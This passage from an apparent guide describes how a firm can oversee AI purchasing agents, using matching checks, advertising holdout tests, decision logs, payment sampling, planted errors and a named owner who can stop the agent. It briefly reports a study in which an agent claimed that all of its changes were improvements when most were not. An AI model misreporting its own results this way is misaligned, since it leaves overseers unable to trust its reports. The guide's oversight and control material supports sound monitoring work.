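| Three-way matching on the agent's own records | Misses it | Catches it if the order still has the old price | Misses it |
| Three-way matching with a locked order and the clerk's count | Catches it if the software marks deliveries as paid for | Catches it | Catches it |
| Duplicate detection | Catches it if the invoice number is the same | Misses it | Misses it |
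| Bank reconciliation | Catches it if the ledger has one payment | Misses it unless the ledger has $320 | Misses it |
| Supplier's statement | Catches it if the supplier is honest | Misses it | Misses it |

The clerk's count is the most useful record in this table, but it only works for physical goods. For a report or a software licence, the nearest equivalent is a short message to the person who is supposed to use it.

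### Dividing the work among several agents

Giving requesting, approving, paying and recording to four different agents restores segregation of duties only on paper if they all rely on the same information. When people did these jobs, the supervisor knew the scanners and the clerk saw the box, so each of them could object for a different reason. Four agents that read the same shipping email will all conclude that eight cases arrived. Even perfect models would make this mistake if the email were wrong, and the research on panels of AI judges found that real models also share errors.

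Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much a checker gains from being smarter and how much from seeing different evidence. An AI agent repeatedly edited a sign-up page, and a visitor simulation that the agent could not reach counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed that all 54 of its changes were improvements, but 56% of them did nothing or made things worse.

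A stronger model judged the changes in some of the runs. It could read the whole page, the change and its own past verdicts, but it could not see the sign-ups, and it was told to reject changes by default. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups. Its reasons sounded sensible, as when it approved customer praise beside the sign-up button, but sign-ups then fell by 10. When Park and Choi gave the same judge a task where it could check success by reading the page, it made no such mistakes.

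This was a small pilot, with one agent model and three runs of six changes for each arrangement, and real customers are messier than simulated ones. Still, the result fits the packing tape example well. A second agent can check the first agent's paperwork for consistency, but it needs the clerk's count to check more than that.

For the example firm, a useful division might look like this.

| Duty | Who does it | What they rely on | What they cannot do |
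|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Purchasing agent | Stock records | Approve or pay |
| Approve | A second agent, or a person for held orders | The budget, the equipment list and the supplier's contract | Change the request |
| Confirm delivery | Receiving clerk | The box | Change the order |
| Pay | Ordinary software | The approved order, the clerk's count and the stored bank account | Add a supplier |
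| Record | Ordinary software | The bank's list | Pay |
| Add suppliers and change bank details | A named person | A phone call to a known number | Place orders |

Two of these jobs, multiplying six by $40 and copying a bank's list, don't need AI. Ordinary software does both reliably, and no one can change the result by arguing with it.

Purchasing and payment are separate only if the agents' permissions keep them separate. If all the agents log in with the same account, the purchasing agent can probably pay as well. Gong notes that one account may host several agents with different mandates, so a record that names only the account doesn't show which agent acted.

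### When eBay stopped advertising

A payment for tape the firm didn't need would pass every check so far. The benefit of spending is hardest to judge in advertising, where a firm pays to influence other people's decisions. The classic evidence comes from eBay, which paid search engines to show its adverts above the ordinary results.

In March 2012, eBay stopped advertising on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines for searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", but kept those adverts on Google for comparison. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free results on the same page, so eBay had been paying for visitors who would nearly all have come anyway.

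eBay tested adverts for other searches, such as "used guitar", by stopping them on Google in about 30% of the 210 television market areas in the United States and continuing them elsewhere. Sales in the two groups of areas barely diverged.

The usual way to judge such adverts was to compare spending with sales. Even after adjusting for region and season, that method put eBay's return above 1,600%. The experiment put it at −63%, so a dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents of revenue. The estimate is imprecise, but its whole range, from −124% to −3%, is negative.

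The two methods disagree so much because people search for things they already want to buy. They click on the advert and then buy, and the advert gets the credit. Blake and colleagues found that the adverts did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. A little-known company might well get a better return, since people who don't know it exists can't find it without an advert. The experiments measured short-term sales, so they may have missed slower effects.

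### How to run a holdout test

In a holdout test, a firm stops spending in a randomly chosen part of the market and compares sales there with sales elsewhere. Suppose the example firm also gives an advertising agent $100,000 a month and sells in 40 regions. It picks 20 regions at random and switches off the adverts there for a month.

| | 20 regions with adverts | 20 regions without |
|---|---|---|
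| Sales in the month before | $1,020,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sales during the test | $1,030,000 | $960,000 |
| Change | +$10,000 | −$40,000 |

The adverts brought in $50,000, the difference between the two changes. (Comparing only the test month would give $70,000, because the regions with adverts were already $20,000 ahead.) The advertising site's dashboard credits the adverts in those 20 regions with $200,000.

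share that would have happened anyway = 1 − extra sales ÷ credited sales = 1 − 50,000 ÷ 200,000 = 75%

The adverts in those 20 regions cost $50,000. If the firm keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, the adverts earned $15,000, which is $35,000 less than they cost. The dashboard would have shown a profit of $10,000 for the same regions. Across all 40 regions, the loss is $70,000 a month, more than twenty times what the firm loses to its 60 wrong payments.

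The agent may spoil the test by moving the money it saved into the other 20 regions, so someone has to set fixed budgets beforehand. The firm must also count all its sales, whether customers buy in a shop or through an online marketplace. According to *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026), the main strength of a holdout is that it captures the drop in total purchases among people who don't see the advert, wherever they buy. Ordinary variation in sales can also hide the advert's effect, so the test needs enough regions and weeks. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) calls randomized tests the recognized solution but warns that they can be too imprecise to settle whether a campaign worked.

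Companies often worry about losing sales during the test. If the dashboard had been right, the example firm would have lost $60,000 of profit in the regions without adverts and saved $50,000 on advertising. The test would then have cost it $10,000, a reasonable price for checking a budget of $1.2 million a year.

### When the seller spends the budget and reports the results

Automated campaigns have spread since eBay's experiments. In Advantage+ campaigns, Meta sells the ads, and its software picks the audience, shifts the budget and reports the sales. Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) analysed 640 tests of Meta's advertising, some of which compared these campaigns directly with manually managed ones.

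Meta's figures showed a 2.4% higher return for automated campaigns than for manual ones, but the experiments showed a 12% lower return, and 58% of brands did better with manual campaigns. For every $100 of sales that Meta reported, manual campaigns brought in about $12 more than automated ones. AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)* quotes Haus's chief strategy officer, who suspects that the software is so good at finding likely buyers that it shows adverts to people who were going to buy anyway. eBay had the same problem, and it would get worse as the software got better at finding those buyers.

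The result also depended on when it was measured. The automated campaigns were 9% ahead halfway through the tests but fell behind later, as people who had seen the manual campaigns kept buying. A firm that stopped its test after two weeks could have chosen the wrong type of campaign.

Haus sells these tests, so it gains when advertisers distrust Meta's numbers. Even so, its tests of whole accounts found that Meta's adverts raised the main measure of a brand's business by 19% on average, and that a count based only on clicks understated their effect by 15%. Meta's figures can therefore be too low as well as too high. Test results also go out of date. A newer Meta setting, meant to favour people who would buy only because of an advert, beat the standard one in only 43% of Haus's tests in 2025, but did better than the standard one when Haus repeated the analysis in July 2026. Haus's *Is Meta's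 Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* judges both settings by holdouts, since Meta's own reports would show only which setting is given more credit.

Two other comparisons found much bigger gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*, reports on 663 experiments in which the typical effect on early steps towards a purchase was 83% according to machine-learning estimates but 29% according to randomized tests. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, studied adverts that TikTok bought to attract new users. In eight examples from two markets, TikTok's ordinary accounting overstated the number of extra users by 179% to 334%, which means that 64% to 77% of the users it credited to adverts would have come anyway. TikTok was the buyer and did the counting itself, so the seller's self-interest isn't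 needed to explain the gap.

Self-interest may also lead an advertising platform to overstate its results. In 2025 a former product manager told a London employment tribunal that Meta had inflated the returns on its Shops adverts by 17% to 19% by counting shipping and tax as revenue, according to Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’: Meta accused of inflating Shops ad performance*. Meta rejects the allegations. An advertiser could check for such inflation without waiting for the tribunal by comparing the sales total Meta reports with its own sales records.

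That comparison also catches technical breakdowns. In Search Engine Land's *4 times PPC automation still needs a human touch*, the consultant Sarah Stemen describes large advertisers whose websites stopped reporting sales to the advertising system after an update. One waited a month for the repair, and in the meantime Stemen adjusted the bids by hand because the automation was working from bad data. A firm that checks reported sales against its own orders every day would notice such a fault the next morning.

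Sellers also offer to run the experiments. Google's *About Performance Max experiments* describes a tool that measures what Google's automated campaigns add. This is better than no test, but Google then spends the money, reports the results and runs the test that checks them. Li and colleagues suggest that a firm that can't run experiments all the time use an occasional one to correct its daily figures. Their method cut the error by 91% over 18 rounds of tests. The example firm could do a crude version by dividing the sales its dashboard reports by four until its next holdout.

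### What a decision log has to hold

Suppose an auditor asks in March why the firm bought that tape in November. The agent can write an explanation in March, but only from whatever it can still find. Gong proposes keeping a fixed bundle of evidence with each payment and notes that no common standard for such a bundle exists yet. For the packing tape, the bundle might contain the following.

| What the log holds | Example | Who or what writes it |
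|---|---|---|
| The instruction and limits in force that day | Keep tape in stock, up to $600 a month | The person who approved them |
| Which agent acted, and on which model version | Purchasing agent, updated 9 November | Payment software |
| Copies of what the agent read | Two cases in stock, three suppliers' price pages | The software that fetched them |
| The agent's stated reason | Cheapest supplier that delivers within a week | The agent |
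| Checks, approvals and refusals | Within the limit, no approval needed | Payment software |
| The payment | $320, with the account number | The bank |
| The delivery | Six cases | Receiving clerk |
| What happened afterwards | $80 claimed back from the supplier | Accounts payable clerk |

Only one line in the log comes from the agent, and it should be labeled as the agent's claim. The log should keep copies of price pages rather than links, because a supplier may change its prices and the link would then show the new ones. It should also include refused attempts, so that reviewers can see when an agent keeps trying things it isn't allowed to do.

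Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If the clerk miscounted, the correction goes on a new line below the old one. Park and Choi adopted this rule after running an agent in a real business for six weeks and finding that overwritten fields became a source of false information. They didn't test the rule by itself.

Storage is cheap. At a megabyte per payment, the example firm would keep 12 gigabytes a month. Reading the log takes more work, and an AI model given that job can be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the recorded actions supported the agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported. Fixed comparisons, such as checking the number of cases ordered against the number counted, don't depend on a reader's judgment.

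### How people can report a payment that looks wrong

Some errors never appear in the firm's records, and the people who know about them work elsewhere. Suppliers and customers provided about a third of the tips in the fraud investigators' data. A firm that lets an agent run its purchasing mailbox may stop hearing from these people without noticing, because the agent will answer their messages politely and file them.

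Every order and payment notice should therefore carry the payment's reference number and a phone number and email address that reach a person. The box should carry the same details, so that a warehouse worker who finds batteries that don't fit any of the equipment can report them in a minute. The agent may look up the order, but only a person should be able to close a complaint, and that person should be able to put further payments to the supplier on hold.

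People complain mostly about errors that hurt them. A supplier that hasn't been paid will phone within days, but one that was paid twice may keep quiet, so the firm shouldn't treat a lack of calls as proof that it isn't overpaying. Criminals will also call the number, so whoever answers can take a report from anyone but shouldn't change bank account details just because a caller asks.

### What the checks cost and what they find

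The table gives invented monthly figures for the example firm, at $30 an hour, and counts each of its 60 wrong payments once.

| Check | Cost | Wrong payments found | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detection, with a person looking at 40 flagged payments | $60 | 9 | $450 |
| Invoice price against order price | $90 | 14 | $112 |
| Clerk counts all 3,000 boxes | $500 | 12 | $480 |
| Bank reconciliation | $150 | 3 | $150 |
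| Statements from the 20 largest suppliers | $150 | 1 | $50 |
| A person who answers complaints | $300 | 5 | $250 |
| Total | $1,250 | 44 | $1,492 |

Together the checks save barely more than they cost. Comparing prices finds the most errors but recovers little, because the firm gets back only the overcharge, about $8 each time. Most of the other 16 errors are purchases the firm didn't need, which none of these checks would catch.

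The firm can do better by checking selectively. If a fifth of the boxes hold orders above $100 and account for $300 of the $480, counting only those boxes costs $100. Asking suppliers for statements once a quarter instead of every month saves another $100. A holdout test might take an analyst a week, but in the example it found more waste than all the other checks combined, so a firm with a large advertising budget should probably start with that test.

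The complaint line costs $50 a month more than it recovers from ordinary errors, but it is still worth keeping. Suppose a forged invoice sends $20,000 to a thief's account. The ledger matches the bank's records and the goods arrived as ordered, so neither check reveals the theft. Then the real supplier phones to ask where its money is. If the call comes soon enough for the bank to recover half, that $10,000 covers the cost of running the line for nearly three years.

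## Sample completed payments and plant known errors

The example firm's record checks find 44 of its 60 wrong payments each month. A real firm would see only the 44 and couldn't tell whether it had missed 16 others or 600. To find out, it can closely check a small random sample of completed payments. It can also plant a few known errors among the real payments and count how many its reviewers catch.

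### How many payments to look at

If a share p of payments is wrong, a randomly chosen payment is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance that the sample contains an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a monthly sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of containing an error, so a perfect reviewer would find nothing in most months. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 598 payments. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) uses a formula of the same form to set the number of random draws in an election audit.

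A reviewer may also look at a wrong payment and see nothing wrong with it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the body that oversees American auditors, treats this as a separate risk from drawing an unlucky sample. PCAOB warns that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material error. If the reviewer recognises a share d of wrong payments, the formula becomes:

chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

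| Wrong payments the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in 100 payments | Chance in 598 payments | Payments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 95% | 598 |
| 60% | 26% | 83% | 998 |
| 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 7% | 33% | About 4,400 |

Using a bigger sample to make up for a poor reviewer is expensive. Reviewing 100 payments at five minutes each takes just over eight hours and costs $250, while reviewing 998 costs almost $2,500. In five minutes, a reviewer can ask the person who received the goods whether they needed them, which none of the record checks cover.

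On average, 100 payments contain half an error, worth $25, so checking the sample costs the firm more than it recovers. The $250 check is useful because it helps the firm estimate an upper limit on the number of wrong payments. If 3% of payments were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error 95% of the time. A clean sample therefore makes it unlikely that more than about 360 payments a month are wrong. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of errors, that limit rises to about 590.

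Auditors often tolerate higher error rates than a firm would want from its agent. Guidance from HUD OIG (2011), the watchdog of the US housing department, treats an exception rate of 5% to 10% as tolerable. By the first formula, a sample of 45 items with no errors is enough to rule out a 5% error rate with 90% confidence. But at the example firm, a 5% error rate would mean 600 wrong payments a month, ten times the usual number.

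### Give every dollar the same chance

A random sample of payments gives a $9 box of pens the same chance of review as a $20,000 machine. Monetary-unit sampling selects dollars instead. The firm lists the month's payments with a running total, picks dollars at random from the $600,000, and reviews the whole payment that each dollar belongs to. A $500 payment is then ten times as likely to be reviewed as a $50 one.

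To set the sample size, the firm decides on a tolerable error, the largest total of wrong spending that it is prepared to overlook. With a tolerable error of $12,000:

sample size = total spending × reliability factor ÷ tolerable error = 600,000 × 3.00 ÷ 12,000 = 150

The accounting firm Patron Accounting lists the factor of 3.00 for 95% confidence when the sample contains no errors. The factor follows from the same reasoning as before. If $12,000 is wrong, 2% of the dollars are wrong, and the chance that 150 random dollars include none of the wrong ones is just under 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰).

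The software divides $600,000 by 150 to get an interval of $4,000. It picks a random starting point in the first $4,000 and then takes every 4,000th dollar. Any payment of $4,000 or more is certain to be sampled, and a $50 payment has one chance in 80. Reviewing 150 payments costs $375.

However, $3,000 of the example firm's spending is wrong in an ordinary month, so a sample of 150 dollars will include at least one wrong dollar about 53% of the time. If one sampled payment is entirely wrong, the factor rises to 4.75 and the ceiling on the month's errors becomes 4.75 × $4,000, or $19,000. Patron Accounting's formula allows for expected errors by subtracting 1.6 times their value from the tolerable error, which increases the sample to 250 dollars and shrinks the interval to $2,400. One entirely wrong payment then puts the ceiling at $11,400.

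The firm should compare this ceiling with its limit, not just count the errors in the sample. In an example from HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, an account passes because its ceiling of $28,702.70 is below the $29,000 limit.

According to the National Academies, an accountant named Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton developed what was apparently the first version of this method. It assumes that errors are overpayments no larger than the recorded amount. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* recommends the method where errors are few and overstatements are more likely than understatements. The method cannot find a $900 bill that the agent failed to pay, because none of that bill's dollars are on the list to be sampled.

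### Random payments, random dollars or suspicious payments

The best way to choose payments to sample depends on which errors the firm most wants to find. For each of two very different problems, the table shows how likely each sample is to include at least one example.

| What the firm reviews | One forged invoice for $20,000 | 500 unwanted charges of $3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random payments | Less than 1% | 99% |
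| 150 random dollars | Certain | 31% |
| 100 payments that look suspicious | High if a rule covers new bank accounts | Low unless somebody thought of a rule for them |

A firm can sample by payment to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes, or by dollar to estimate how much money is at stake. Selecting by risk finds the most errors per hour of review. The firm should include some payments that its approver let through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of people's agreements with an AI system to detect rubber-stamping.

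Part of the sample must stay random because risk rules find only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Also, ten errors among 100 suspicious payments can't be used to estimate how many there are in the other 11,900. *Checking election outcome accuracy* therefore recommends that auditors check suspicious-looking units in addition to the random ones. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) also describes ways to combine targeted and random selection. It notes that errors in both elections and accounts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make ordinary statistical approximations very inaccurate.

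A firm can also make suspicious payments more likely to be sampled without excluding the rest. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that can use an AI system's predictions to set each payment's chance of selection. The estimate corrects for these differences, so a payment with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. The method's margin of error stays valid however often reviewers check the results, so the firm can stop reviewing as soon as the margin is narrow enough. An ordinary margin of error becomes unreliable if reviewers keep checking and stop when they like the answer.

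Whichever method it uses, the firm should draw the sample from the bank's list of completed payments instead of the agent's.

### Catching slow drift

A monthly sample of 100 payments is too small to detect a gradual change. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the sample would still contain no errors more than a third of the time. The example firm's record checks together find about ten errors a week, and those errors are a better source of evidence for such a change.

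A cumulative sum adds up small excesses that look harmless one at a time. Suppose the firm wants to know if the weekly count rises from 10 to 14. It uses the midpoint, 12, as its reference:

new total = last week's total + errors found this week − 12, or zero if the result is negative

It investigates when the total reaches 10.

| Week | Errors found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
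| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 6 | 13 | 5 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 |

No single week stands out, because chance alone produces 16 or more errors in a week two or three times a year. But the total passes 10 in week eight. With these settings, and if errors occur independently, the test should raise a false alarm only once every few years. A lower trigger would detect drift sooner but waste more of the staff's time on false alarms. If the number of payments changes much from week to week, the firm should adjust the reference to match.

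The test can run on prices too. If a wholesaler overcharges by 5% all summer, no single invoice will look strange, but a running total of the differences from last year's prices will climb steadily.

A rising count may also mean that the checks have improved. Worse, the count can stay at ten a week while the agent makes twice as many errors and the checks catch half as large a share of them. To tell changes in the agent from changes in the checks, the firm has to measure what share of errors the checks catch.

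### What planted errors can measure

A planted error is a known false item placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Programmers in the 1970s planted known faults in software to estimate how many real faults they were missing. They borrowed the idea from an American air-defence system that used a similar method to keep radar operators alert.

Suppose somebody plants 20 errors among 3,000 of the example firm's payments. A reviewer reads through the payments and finds 12 of the 20 planted errors and 9 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewer catches 60% of the real errors too.

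real errors present = real errors found × planted ÷ planted found = 9 × 20 ÷ 12 = 15

The reviewer therefore missed about six real errors. This estimate is rough because the firm planted only 20 errors. Wilson's formula gives a range of 39% to 78% for the reviewer's true detection rate, which puts the number of real errors between about 12 and 23. If the firm plants 20 a month for six months and the reviewer finds 72 of the 120, the range for the detection rate narrows to between 51% and 68%.

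The estimate is wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones. If the planted ones are easier and the reviewer catches 30% of real errors, there were 30 real errors and the reviewer missed 21. If the planted ones are harder and the reviewer catches 90%, there were ten real errors and the reviewer missed one.

Counting each kind of error separately shows the firm where to improve its checks. For example, the reviewer might find nine of ten planted overcharges but only three of ten planted unneeded purchases. If six of the nine real errors found were overcharges and three were unneeded purchases, the estimate becomes about 7 overcharges and 10 unneeded purchases, or 17 errors in total. Nearly all the missed errors would then be unneeded purchases.

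Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. A firm that plants only inflated prices and duplicate invoices wouldn't learn whether its reviewers notice missing credit notes or discounts. Litvak didn't measure false positives, and doesn't know how well the planted errors match those in real papers.

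Planted errors also show what share of errors the reviewer catches, which the sampling formula needs. Suppose the example firm reviews 100 random payments a month for six months and finds two real errors, and its reviewer catches 60% of the planted ones. Its best estimate of the error rate is 2 ÷ (600 × 0.6), or 0.56%, which is about 67 wrong payments a month. Using Patron Accounting's factor of 6.30 for two errors, and treating the 60% as exact, the firm can be 95% confident that the true figure is below about 210 a month. The upper limit from its trial before launch was 810. The six months of review took 50 hours and covered 600 of 72,000 payments.

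### Fake guns at the airport

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the screener learns that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. These findings are encouraging, but much of the performance data is secret.

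A false threat is a fair test only if it looks real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 pictures containing false threats. By their ratings, 34% of the pictures had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of pictures of loose items in a tray but only 8% of pictures of bags. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the false threats, but that figure may overstate their ability to detect real ones if they had learned to recognise the fakes.

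*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the American system worked in practice. The TSA, the agency in charge of airport screening, reviewed images that screeners nearly always found or often missed, in case they were too easy or unrealistically hard. But some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so airports switched the projection off for long periods. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

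The TSA also tests screeners by secretly sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff ran these tests until the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. At the example firm, a clerk who plants errors for the colleague at the next desk would also struggle to keep the test secret.

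### Whether planting improves detection

People miss rare errors partly because they come to expect none, and planted errors can change that expectation. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T or O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the real displays. In one experiment, adding 50 planted targets to 150 real displays raised detection of the real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. In another, which tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, or about a quarter fewer misses. False alarms stayed very rare.

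When all the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. Feedback after planted items helped people find the letter that Becker and colleagues planted less often. This suggests that the example firm should plant several kinds of error and tell the reviewer about each one soon afterwards.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favourable result. They compared two ways of using the same amount of reviewers' time on images that loosely imitated mammograms. Either two people looked at each image, or one person did and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The second method produced more hits but also more false alarms. They found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from other things, and advised against a clinical trial.

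A false alarm at the example firm usually leads to a five-minute phone call that costs $2.50, whereas one at a hospital can lead to a needless biopsy. The firm would gain if a reviewer made ten extra calls and stopped one more $50 payment, even if the reviewer's judgement hadn't improved.

Chen and Howe also note that the effect of a burst of targets fades within a few dozen items, so the firm should spread its planted errors through the month. The detection rate it measures applies while planting continues and may fall if planting stops.

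### A safe procedure

A planted error is a false financial record, so a careless test could cause the loss it is meant to prevent. The example firm could take the following steps.

1. Someone who takes no part in the review, such as the firm's outside accountant, creates the items and keeps the list. The accountant dates each entry before the item goes in, so that nobody can later pass off a real theft as a test.
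2. The accountant copies a real, correct payment, keeps the original and changes one thing, such as $40 a case to $46. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for testing AI judgement in science.
3. The accountant puts the copy only on the review screen, never in the ledger or the bank's system, so it can't move money.
4. The reviewer handles it like any other payment. It counts as found only if the reviewer names the planted fault.
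5. The reviewer learns the answer soon afterwards, and the accountant removes the item and confirms that nothing was paid.

This procedure tests only the review of completed payments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader measure for companies whose AI agents write code: the share of planted flaws that get past every AI monitor and human reviewer. The measure has a precedent in American medical laboratories, which test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

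To measure its whole chain of checks, the example firm has to submit false invoices at the start of the chain. This is riskier because the agent may try to pay them. The payment software should block their reference numbers, and the invoices should name an account that can't receive money, in case the block fails. If the AI checker stops 14 of 20 false invoices and the approver stops two more, the firm would have paid the other four, or 20%.

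When reviewers miss an item, the firm should first check what information they were shown. If six of eight missed items were second charges for the same delivery, perhaps the screen doesn't show earlier payments. Adding them would help every reviewer, whereas a reprimand would change at most one person's behaviour.

A firm also needs to make sure the repair happens. GAO found that the TSA's reports on its covert tests recommended improvements, but airports didn't have to adopt them and the TSA didn't track whether they had. GAO reports that the TSA later began monitoring each airport's progress. But in 2019 GAO found that a new process for fixing the weaknesses still hadn't fully worked.

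### Objections from the people under test

Staff may reasonably resent being tricked, so the firm should tell them that it plants errors, though not when. Chen and Howe told their participants, since they couldn't deceive radiologists in a real clinic, and hits still went up. The feedback should be honest too. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that raised detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. An employer that did this would probably lose its reviewers' trust the first time one of them checked.

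Tests are also more stressful when someone's job depends on them. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Scoring individuals takes a lot of data, however. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends pooling results and using a large, representative set of images. If a clerk at the example firm finds three of five planted errors one month and four the next, that isn't enough data to show improvement.

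Reviewers can game the test by learning what the fakes look like or by flagging nearly everything. Fakes copied from real invoices are harder to spot. Counting false alarms as well as the planted errors caught shows who is flagging too much, though the firm shouldn't punish an honest query about a payment that turns out to be fine.

The remaining objection is the time this takes. Each planted error takes ten minutes to create and five to review, so 20 a month take five hours and cost $150. Adding the random sample of 100 payments brings the total to $400. The firm already spends $900 a month on its approver and $1,250 on record checks, and without such a test it can't tell whether those catch most of its errors or hardly any. If $400 is too much, the firm can plant ten errors a month, but a reliable figure will take twice as long.

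## Give a named person the knowledge, time and power to stop spending

A firm that samples payments and plants errors knows roughly how many wrong payments its checks catch. But catching a wrong payment prevents more like it only if somebody corrects the cause. The barista at the Stockholm café could display the agent's strangest purchases, but apparently he couldn't stop it from making more. At Knight Capital, it was nobody's job to act on the emails about the fault.

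Smaller errors can go unfixed for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer at the example firm notices one of the misread $2.40 delivery fees in the first week and tells the bookkeeper, who claims it back. Neither can change the agent's instructions, so the agent keeps paying the fee on 1,000 orders a month. If the firm takes three months to correct them, the fee costs it $7,200.

### What the owner does

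Each agent should have one owner, a named employee who answers for what the agent spends and can stop it. One person may own several agents, but two people shouldn't share one, because each may assume the other is checking. The best owner is usually someone who used to do the work, which at the example firm means the accounts payable clerk or the buyer. A manager who has promised the board savings from the agent would be a poor choice.

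The owner can't do everything. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concerns companies that make large AI models, but its division of labour would suit a much smaller firm. It separates four roles: owning a risk, overseeing the owner, providing support and monitoring, and providing assurance, which means checking independently that the arrangements work. It also lists staff, money, information and computing power as resources these people need. At the example firm, the finance director could oversee the owner, the clerks who run the record checks could provide support, and the outside accountant who plants the errors could provide assurance.

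The owner needs a written list of what to look at, with a reason to stop the agent beside each item.

| How often | What the owner looks at | When the owner stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| As they arrive | Held payments and alarms | Nobody can explain an alarm within ten minutes |
| Every day | The previous day's spending through each card, account and key | Money has left by a route that isn't on the firm's list |
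| Every week | Errors from the record checks, with their running total | The total passes its trigger and the cause is still spreading |
| Every month | The random sample, the planted errors and the caps | The likely number of wrong payments is above the finance director's limit |
| After each update | A trial on old purchases | The new version fails cases that the old one passed |

The owner also needs a small budget to pay for things such as an accountant's time or a supplier's cancellation fee. The owner should be able to lower the agent's caps without anyone else's approval, but should need a second signature to raise them.

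Most important, the owner must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. An hour's stop costs the example firm about $50 in late fees and rushed deliveries, while the fault described earlier costs $2,000 an hour. Stopping is therefore worthwhile whenever

chance of a fault × $2,000 > $50

which means whenever the chance is above 2.5%, or one in 40. An owner who follows this rule will stop the agent many times for nothing, and the firm has to accept that in advance. If the owner has to justify each false stop to an annoyed sales team, the next stop will come later. (The threshold depends on the work. If the agent buys parts for a production line, an hour without it may cost thousands.)

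Someone also has to build a way to stop the agent from spending. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends that developers put shutdown controls outside the agent's own reasoning, where it can't tamper with them. For the example firm, this means being able to freeze the card at the bank, cancel the agent's keys to the cloud account and block new orders in the payment software. It also describes IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing an agent down and ends by shutting it off for good. An owner who can put one supplier on hold or halve a spending cap will probably act earlier than one who can only switch everything off.

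A month has about 720 hours, and a full-time owner is at work for about 168 of them, so most faults in an agent that runs around the clock will start while the owner is away. Automatic limits have to cover the nights. A deputy with the same powers and working passwords should cover holidays. The deputy should not already be busy with other work, as the team covering for Citigroup's monitors was in 2022. If neither person is available for a whole day, the agent's spending cap should fall to an amount the firm can afford to lose.

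One person should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should require both the owner and the finance director. Before they restart it, they should know what went wrong or have blocked the supplier or type of purchase involved. They should also test the fixed agent on the orders that failed, without real money, and check the bank's list for orders that were half finished when it stopped. The agent can then run for a day under a low cap, say $5,000 instead of $30,000.

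### How many agents one person can own

The example firm can work out the owner's hours from its approvals, samples and alarms. The rule that trips at five payments in five minutes gives about 120 false alarms a month, about 28 of them in office hours. At night, the owner relies on the hourly stop. The other amounts come from the firm's earlier figures, except the last three rows and the ten minutes for each cause, which are guesses.

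| Task | Amount each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Held payments | 360, at five minutes each | 30 |
| Random sample and planted errors | 120, at five minutes each | 10 |
| Alarms in office hours | 28, at five minutes each | 2.3 |
| Finding the causes of errors from the record checks | 44, at ten minutes each | 7.3 |
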